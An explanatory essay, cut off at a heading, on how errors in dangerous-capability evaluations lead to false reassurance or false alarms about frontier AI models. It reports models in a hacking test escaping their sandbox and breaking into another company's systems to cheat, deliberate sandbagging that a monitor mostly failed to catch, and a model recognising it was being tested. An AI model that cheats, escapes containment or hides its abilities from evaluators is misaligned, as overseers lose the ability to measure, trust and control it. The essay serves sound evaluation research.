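# How AI Evaluators Introduce Error into Safety Judgments

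## What a safety judgment rests on

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous skills and use the results to decide which models to release and under what restrictions. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. The evaluator is whoever designs, runs, grades or reports the test. This is usually a team at the company, but sometimes an outside firm, a nonprofit or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. A safety judgment is a conclusion, drawn from the results, about whether the model is safe enough for a given use.

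That judgment can go wrong in two directions. False reassurance means judging a model safe, or incapable of some harm, when it is not, which puts a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm means judging a model dangerous when it is not, which can burden users with unnecessary safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice about the coming release of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the extra checks on a model with dangerous hacking skills would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

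CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, ties a model's danger to a believable path to harm and the obstacles the model removes from it. A model that is good at virology is therefore not necessarily dangerous, because the danger also depends on who uses it and what that person already has. Separate tests, called propensity tests, measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Both can matter at once, as in an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when models in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test.

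### One evaluation, from threat to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the standard procedure to four steps: list the ways a model could cause harm, design safe stand-in tasks ("proxy tasks") for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take precautions if it can. Real evaluations have more steps than these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes one test in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

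Anthropic considers the threat of a well-funded team that wants to build a new kind of biological or chemical weapon but lacks one of the few world-class specialists who could design it. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could stand in for that specialist. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company or a law requires extra precautions. Testing this directly would mean designing a weapon, so Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics use a harmless task that calls for related skills. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score of unknown origin. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, so the model's results can be compared with theirs. The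 sequences are unpublished to guard against contamination (a model's access, in training or during the test, to the questions or answers).

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing time. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 little prompting, a graphics processor, standard scientific software, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The human participants had two to three hours. Anthropic ran the task eight times and sent the outputs to Dyno, which graded them against the same rubric it uses for people. One score measured how well the predictions ranked the sequences, and another measured how good the best design was. Anthropic then averaged the scores across the runs and compared the averages with the 75th percentile of the human participants and with the best human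 participant.

Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile on both scores. On prediction it also beat the 90th, and one of its eight runs did better than the best human. Anthropic still concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. It treats a high score on the RNA task as necessary but not sufficient for crossing, and it based the decision largely on the judgment of experts who had worked with the model on weapons scenarios. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, reassured users when they faced real obstacles, and planned experiments badly. This evidence is less firm than a test score. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings the card describes, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a zero. The experts also mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat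 weaker in the very abilities on which the decision rested, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

Anthropic chose the threat, the threshold, the computing budget and the number of runs, wrote the report and made the decision. An outside company helped build the task and did the grading. This division of labour was fairly typical, since Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of this model in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with more outside testers. The nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biology capabilities, and the security firm Irregular tested its hacking. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily the model could evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of the model acting over many steps. An internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided that they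 were good enough for release.

### From "it failed" to "it is safe"

When a model does badly on such a test, the step to "safe" usually goes unstated. Barnett and Thiergart point out the assumption underneath: if evaluators cannot get a model to do the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability. Written out, the argument runs like this. ("Pass" here means doing the tasks well enough to reach the threshold, so a pass is the bad news.)

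1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass this test.
2. The evaluators ran and graded the test properly.
3. The model failed.
4. The report of the test is complete.
5. So the model lacks the capability.

More careful versions of this argument add conditions. The standard form in *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the model still fail after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and that fine-tuning reliably bring out the capability. It also requires that the testers be about as good as real users at thinking up ways to cause harm, and that the model stay incapable while it is in use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks the same kind of argument about hacking into claims and lists "defeaters", which are ways each claim could be false. One defeater is that evaluators may pick tasks the model is bad at because the company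 wants to release it.

Each kind of evaluator error breaks the argument at a different place.

| Premise | Evaluator errors that break it |
|---|---|
| A capable model would pass | Weak elicitation; proxy tasks that a dangerous model could do without; unanswerable questions; wording or formats that trip a capable model |
| The evaluators ran and graded the test properly | Broken tools; too few runs; bias in human graders or in judges (AI models that grade another model's answers) |
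| The model failed | Counting refusals as inability; setting the pass mark too high; averaging away rare successes |
| The report is complete | Selective reporting: publishing some results and not others in a way that changes what readers conclude |

Most of these push towards false reassurance. Weak elicitation does so almost by definition, because it leaves an elicitation gap between what the evaluator got out of the model and what a capable user could get. Contamination tends to have the opposite effect in a capability test, because a model that has seen the answers scores above its real ability. Commercial pressure has no row of its own, but an evaluator whose employer or client wants to ship the model has a reason to be lenient at every step.

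### Why absence is harder to show than presence

The GPT-6 Astra system card describes one danger that OpenAI found and one that it ruled out. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had one that worked on the official release.

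A working attack directly proves the capability, so evaluators don't need to rely on proxies, and bad prompts or botched runs elsewhere don't invalidate the result. They still have to judge how widely such attacks work, because the threshold refers to "many" systems. The evidence on this was mixed, as Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

OpenAI concluded that Astra is below Critical in biology because it fell well short of the mark on all four current tests. It scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600 in predicting whether altered virus shells would package properly, 0.40 against 0.60 in predicting the effects of mutations on a human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 in predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells. On the fourth test, which uses an error measure where lower is better, its best score was 12.58 against a mark of 9.40. The conclusion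 depends on the four tasks being the right proxies, the marks being in the right place and the elicitation being good enough. OpenAI says the marks for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can prove a model has a capability but cannot establish an upper limit on what it can do, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached that limit. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could and can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions without refusal training. The exception does not cover a model that might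 cause harm on its own initiative, because there is no attacker for evaluators to outperform.

Does a failed test then tell us nothing? Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a more exact answer. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that the model has the capability. Suppose too that the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so that one incapable model in twenty passes anyway, and that it catches 90% of capable models. Then:

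P(capable, given a fail) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 2.6%

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable, and 20 of those fail the test anyway. Of the 800 incapable models, 760 correctly fail. Of the 780 models that fail, 20 (about 2.6%) are therefore dangerous. If weak elicitation cuts the catch rate to 50%, 100 capable models fail, and the chance that a failing model is capable rises to 100 in 860, or about 11.6%. The remaining risk has more than quadrupled, but the published result is a fail in both cases.

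The catch rate affects the reliability of a pass much less than that of a fail. A model that passes the better test has about an 82% probability of being capable (180 of 220), compared with about 71% for the worse test (100 of 140). The false-alarm rate matters most for a pass, and evaluators can often bring it close to zero by checking the work, for instance by running the attack. The catch rate, which matters most for a fail, is hard to measure because doing so requires a supply of models already known to be capable.

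Additional failed tests help only if the tests have different faults. Four independent tests that each catch half of the capable models, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, would lower the probability that the model is capable from 20% to about 1.9%. If one weak set-up spoils all four in the same way, they provide no more evidence than a single test, and the probability stays near 11.6%. A failed test is therefore evidence, contrary to the strongest reading of Barnett and Thiergart, but its weight depends on how often the test catches capable models, which the score does not show.

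### When the model holds back

In the cases so far, the model did its best and the evaluator was at fault. A model can also score low because it underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose true hacking ability poses a "very high" risk, but which evaluators rate "medium" because it deliberately did badly in the tests. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from "prosaic" underelicitation, where the evaluators did not work hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The error is the evaluator's if the model did its best but the set-up, grading or report hid what it could do. A low score caused by sandbagging in an adequate set-up is not the evaluator's error, although never checking for sandbagging is.

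A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which matters most in propensity tests. Anthropic decoded the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1 into text during a long simulated conversation with a distressed user. The text described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model behaved well throughout, but it is hard to say how well that predicts its behavior in a conversation it believes is real.

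One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how little a score alone can establish about a model's ability. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge and a pass mark of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. That means 38 right answers and 16 that were refused or incomplete. The model would have passed if it could answer ten of those 16 correctly, but guessing among four options would have added only about four right answers and left it below the pass mark. The 63% is equally consistent with a model that lacks the knowledge, an evaluator who tested a version trained to refuse when a helpful-only one would have answered, or a model that deliberately hid its ability.

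OpenAI could make the adjustment because refusals show up in the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did. A deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the test shows that it can hide underperformance, not that it does so unprompted. Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 and found no sign of it. The check was light, with another AI model reading the transcripts, and it covered hacking tests and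 tests for a lower biological threshold but not the RNA task.

Another idea comes from clinical psychology, where examiners look for patients who fake memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers to a multiple-choice test scores at chance, so a score well below chance shows that the person knows the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It has not worked so far. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) builds on a pilot in which small models told to underperform did not score significantly below chance in any of 12 test cells. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, mostly favoured certain answer positions whatever the question.

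Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions can raise a low score whatever its cause, so it helps the safety judgment even when evaluators don't know the cause. However, Goemans and colleagues note that a hostile state may have better training examples than the evaluators do, and Barnett and Thiergart note that there are no examples to train on for abilities beyond any human's.

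## Weak elicitation

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to narrow the elicitation gap, the difference between what an evaluator gets out of a model and what a capable user could get. The size of the gap depends on what that user can do to the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Such a prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also counts abilities brought out by fine-tuning and extra computing time, up to the amount a motivated bad actor would use. The two definitions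 differ most for models whose weights anyone can download, because their users can fine-tune them freely.

### What a person could do and what the model might do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting, modifying or building on the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do when an input in real use triggers behavior that never appeared in testing. In both cases the evaluator replaces something unknown with a stand-in at least as dangerous. A red team (people paid to attack the system) stands in for malicious users, and a deliberately pessimistic version of the model stands in for the real one.

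Whether a red team is good enough depends mostly on its labour and skill. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model. The contractors can also read about any better technique that someone publishes. But no team can match the whole machine-learning research community, so a limit set today can become too low as techniques improve. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the test periodically and respond to the results.

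Generalization-bounding elicitation is harder to justify. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, fine-tune the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model holds back only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, fine-tuning never corrects the behavior. The training examples also have to be good enough. Human demonstrations may teach a model to work in a way that suits people better than models. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants.

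Nearly all the measurements below concern what people can get out of a model. They still matter for the other purpose, because a broken tool or a tight time limit lowers any model's score.

### How the techniques raise a score

A better prompt makes clear what counts as success, or has the model write out intermediate steps it can build on. Tools handle work that models do badly, such as exact arithmetic, and let the model see the effects of its actions. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to split up a task. It might require a written plan before the model acts, or have a second copy of the model rate each proposed step.

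Repeated attempts help because models are inconsistent. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts only help someone who can recognise a success, which a hacker usually can, because the attack either works or it doesn't. They also don't help on tasks where the model has no chance of success. On 15 hard coding tasks, *Interaction Scaling* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate levelled off well below 100% when it made separate attempts and kept the best. When the model could see the result of each attempt and revise its work, the rate reached about 98% or more on a budget of 20,000 tokens.

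More computing time lets a model finish long tasks and recover from mistakes. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so long runs often need compaction, where the software replaces earlier text with a summary. Fine-tuning changes the model and can teach it to use a tool or to stop giving up early. Removing refusals keeps the evaluator from counting a refusal as a lack of ability, though it doesn't make the model more capable.

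Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If an enhanced model trained with computing power C performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, and having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate solutions had a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

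*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the improvement as equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, those numbers were minimum values for different techniques, not the two ends of a range. They are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could calculate only a lower bound. They warn that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Many newer models reason step by step without a special prompt, so evaluators should not expect to add the 2023 gains to a current model's score.

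### Two early experiments

In April 2024 Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in programs. Models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because it gave the model a whole source file and required a single answer, with no room to reason or try anything out. They reran two parts of the test with Naptime, a scaffold that let the model browse the code, run Python scripts, inspect the program in a debugger and check whether its attack worked.

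The best score on the "buffer overflow" tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On "advanced memory corruption" it rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of those problems had an unintended easy solution. With that removed, the best Naptime score with GPT-4 Turbo was 0.55. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo also show how much the tools and the repeated attempts each contributed:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption, corrected |
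|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

(All the memory corruption scores in the table come from runs with a more sensitive crash detector. With Meta's original detector, one attempt scored 0.12.)

On the buffer overflow tests, the tools accounted for most of the improvement. On the corrected memory corruption tests, tools alone and extra attempts alone each added 0.06, but together they added 0.29. An evaluator who tried one technique at a time would have seen little benefit from either. The prompt's wording also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on buffer overflow after 20 Naptime attempts, and up to 0.72 when the prompt included a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

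Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work, and did not conclude that the models were dangerous. So although Meta's scores were far too low, its practical conclusion about the models of early 2024 may well have been right.

Nobody knew GPT-4 Turbo's true ceiling, so the Naptime results give only a minimum for the gap. To measure how often elicitation finds a capability the model has, evaluators need models whose ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training each one to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

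On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the locked model's hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even those locked with a different password. Fine-tuning was less reliable when the examples were poor. When a weaker model wrote the answers, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but did not reach its own full ability, however many examples it was trained on. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, could still recover most of the ability if the starting examples were not too bad and the evaluators could recognise a good answer.

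A model that resists elicitation might be harder to unlock than one trained only to give bad answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) therefore adds a test model whose training also changes its internal activity when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes it harder to unlock. Fine-tuning worked well on the 2024 models but may not work as well on models like this one.

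### Hacking tests with larger token budgets

The largest recent measurements come from giving models more tokens. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, much more than most evaluations do. Models released before November 2025 gained relatively little from the larger budgets, while newer ones kept improving. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain requires twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

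AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gap as a time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because AISI has put the longest task in its suite at 12 hours. The increase is still clear, and it fits another result. No model AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

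A cap on the token budget affects long tasks most, because tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. If the most dangerous tasks are also the longest, a capped test is least informative about them. The cap also affects forecasts. AISI found that, among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

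*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger budgets help outside hacking. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same scaffold on five benchmarks, five times per task under each of two conditions. In one condition the model was told whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other it was not. The table compares results at the usual published budget and at the larger one, averaged over the models and both conditions.

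| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M tokens | 10M | 11.7 pp |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 pp |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 pp |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 pp |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 points |

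The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because they are measured from the large budgets evaluators already use there. When AISI measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens instead, it reported a gain of about 25%. HealthBench is a better example of a task where extra tokens don't help, because all six models levelled off within the usual budget, even though that budget was very small.

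These gains somewhat overstate what an ordinary user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. This matters less for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so those scores are lower bounds.

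Other studies found smaller effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. The experiments used 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, which may have been too few to show a gain, or the model may not use long runs well. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with budget, though unevenly. On a test of defensive work, where the model investigates an attack from security records, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. That fits most of these results and is a reason to be especially suspicious of small budgets in hacking tests.

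### Better scaffolds and outside teams

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when the failed runs were counted as wrong answers. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from a better scaffold on those questions. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace cites an earlier result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2%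 with more.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built and tuned for their own models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports almost no difference. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Raising the Claude Code budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

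A plausible explanation is that large gaps appear when a set-up lacks something essential, and that improving a competent scaffold adds much less. Naptime supplied tools and feedback where the original test had none, while METR's scaffolds already had the basics. But the best scaffold may depend on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models and found that switching to a specialised scaffold on GAIA raised some models' scores and lowered others. To measure maximum capability, they recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

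Outside teams can also find what one evaluator missed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how the research group Palisade raised GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF, a hacking benchmark, from a published 40% to 92% in five weeks. Palisade then invited outsiders to enter AI systems in two hacking contests. In the first, Palisade's older system solved 14 of 20 challenges, while four of the seven entries, including Palisade's newer system built on Claude Code, solved 19. In the second, an outside team solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's best entry solved 5. About two-thirds of those 62 challenges required interacting with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. The contests compared whole systems, so the choice of model may also explain some of the difference. None of these scores had determined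 whether a model was released, but in a safety evaluation, 5 out of 62 would have looked like evidence of weak hacking ability.

### METR's procedure

Evaluators therefore have to decide which failures are caused by the model and which by the set-up. In 2024 METR proposed a procedure for this. It aims to estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it.

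Evaluators start with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long to fit in its memory. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, evaluators should use the strongest.

They then run a set of development tasks, separate from the tasks of the final test, and sort the failures into three types:

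| Type | How to recognise it | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix and rerun, patch the error and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses track of earlier information | Leave it as a failure |
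| Tradeoff | A fix is easy for this task but might hurt on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and count what remains as real |

Evaluators improve the set-up on the development tasks until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type. They may also stop once they have addressed the five main causes and find that fixing these only exposes new ones. They run the final test only after this. They must make a good-faith effort to overcome real failures on the development tasks, but must not correct them in the final test. An outside reviewer can check the procedure by reading the transcripts, because every failed run needs an explanation.

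*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme example of a spurious failure, from a rerun of a multiple-choice security test that limited answers to five tokens. The service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 questions. The grading software then searched the error messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

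Most cases are less obvious. In METR's scaffold comparison, GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a nonexistent user, which would probably count as a spurious failure under METR's guidelines. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. It is hard to say whether a better prompt would have prevented that.

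METR also lists warning signs that something is wrong with the evaluation:

- The model often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation, or sometimes passes very hard ones, which suggests that lucky guesses work.
- Scores on the same task vary wildly, for example 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- The total score falls noticeably after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts. Correcting spurious failures should never lower it, so METR treats this as evidence of gaming.
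- The model does much better on the development tasks than on the final test, which suggests that the evaluators fitted the set-up too closely to the development tasks.

Before relying on an elicitation procedure, evaluators should try it on a model whose abilities they already know. METR also suggests an optional trial on a password-locked model, which should score as well as the unlocked version if the procedure works.

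At the end, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, and someone compares the model's projected performance with its actual performance.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure are distinct. The distinction between real and spurious failures is especially uncertain, because a failure with no obvious fix today may have one next month. The guidelines also leave a lot to the judgment of people who may have reasons to want a low score. Still, they require evaluators to explain each failure rather than only report a score.

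AISI published its own checklist in July 2025, divided into scientific rigour, shared knowledge and craft. For rigour, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test answers out of the training data. To share knowledge, they record failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. For craft, they find and fix the worst failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. AISI describes some of this as "evolving norms", and its published summary of the checklist has no equivalent of METR's final declaration. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI reviewed 6,390 of its own test transcripts and found refusals and tool faults among them.

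### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators do not have the resources to try every elicitation method, so however carefully they work, someone might still find a better one. Barnett and Thiergart's argument that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities applies here, and Google DeepMind agrees that there is no clear point at which to stop searching. METR's declaration does not require evaluators to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week.

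This objection is right about proof, but a safety judgment needs a reasonable limit on what particular people could do with the model over a particular period, and rarely needs proof that no method exists. One company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) requires elicitation resources to be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat scenarios. The review calls for the company to state what resources it assumes attackers have. Following AISI's protocol, the company could specify attackers' skill with elicitation techniques, expertise in the subject and access to computing power.

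Once evaluators specify the attacker they are concerned about, some practical excuses for weak elicitation no longer hold. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. Evaluators pay more because they need many tasks and repeated runs. At AISI's average cost, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000, which is still not much for an AI company about to release a major model.

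Skilled labour is harder for evaluators to match. In Palisade's first contest, two teams scored 19 out of 20, one after about 17 hours of work on its system and the other after about 500. Only the team that spent about 500 hours entered the harder contest, so the results do not show how much the extra work helped. Petrov and Volkov propose paying outsiders to compete at elicitation, as Palisade did with a $7,500 prize pool. This would directly measure what other people can achieve, though none of the nine hacking start-ups that Palisade invited to the first contest accepted.

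Google DeepMind considers putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker likely would, but thinks this is probably too cautious and a poor use of resources. It leaves open how much effort is right. This position seems reasonable for a model the company can withdraw or restrict, but it is weaker for one whose weights are public, because the evaluator then has to anticipate techniques nobody has invented yet.

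A safety margin is meant to cover such surprises. Davidson and colleagues propose starting precautions at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR added a margin by projecting the model's time horizon six months ahead under an aggressive assumption about progress. It judged that further development over that period would pose low risk if trends held. Even with this margin, its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation.

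Evaluators can use measured gaps to check whether a margin is large enough. AISI had estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months at a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Six months at that rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.4. But raising the budget to 50 million tokens multiplied the best models' estimated horizon by about seven. An evaluator who tested at the small budget and added six months of expected progress would still have fallen well short of the horizon estimated at the larger budget. Since newer models gain more from extra tokens, a margin based on last year's models is likely to be too small for this year's.

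## Leaked answers and faulty test items

Extra tools and computing time bring out more of a model's ability, but they also give it more chances to come across the answers. Contamination can occur when the developer trains the model on text that contains the test's questions or answers, when the model finds them online while it works, or when the evaluator leaves them within reach in the test environment, for instance in a settings file. Faulty items are a different problem. These are tasks whose grading is wrong, so that correct work fails or incorrect work passes.

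Keeping a test secret does not fully prevent contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private set of clinical genetics questions written from published case reports. Nobody leaked the questions, but the model may well have been trained on the reports.

### Contamination and ordinary learning

Angulo and colleagues call a model's prior access to information contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some route other than the ability the test claims to measure. Every model learns from text, so useful prior knowledge is not contamination in itself. A model that learned from textbooks how a laboratory technique works has learned the subject, unlike one that has memorised "C" as the answer to a particular question, which would probably fail a reworded version.

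Recalling the same information can therefore be legitimate in one test and contamination in another. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to attack a program with a publicly documented flaw. If the evaluator is worried that amateurs will use the model to exploit known flaws, recalling the published description is part of the dangerous ability. If the task is meant to test whether the model can find unknown flaws, recalling the description invalidates the result.

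Some cases fall in between. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause, which suggests that they learned the pattern of the problems rather than the reasoning. Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to choose, before scoring, a set of changes that should make no difference, and then to report the scores with and without those changes. They set no general cut-off for how much the scores may differ.

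### Which way the score moves

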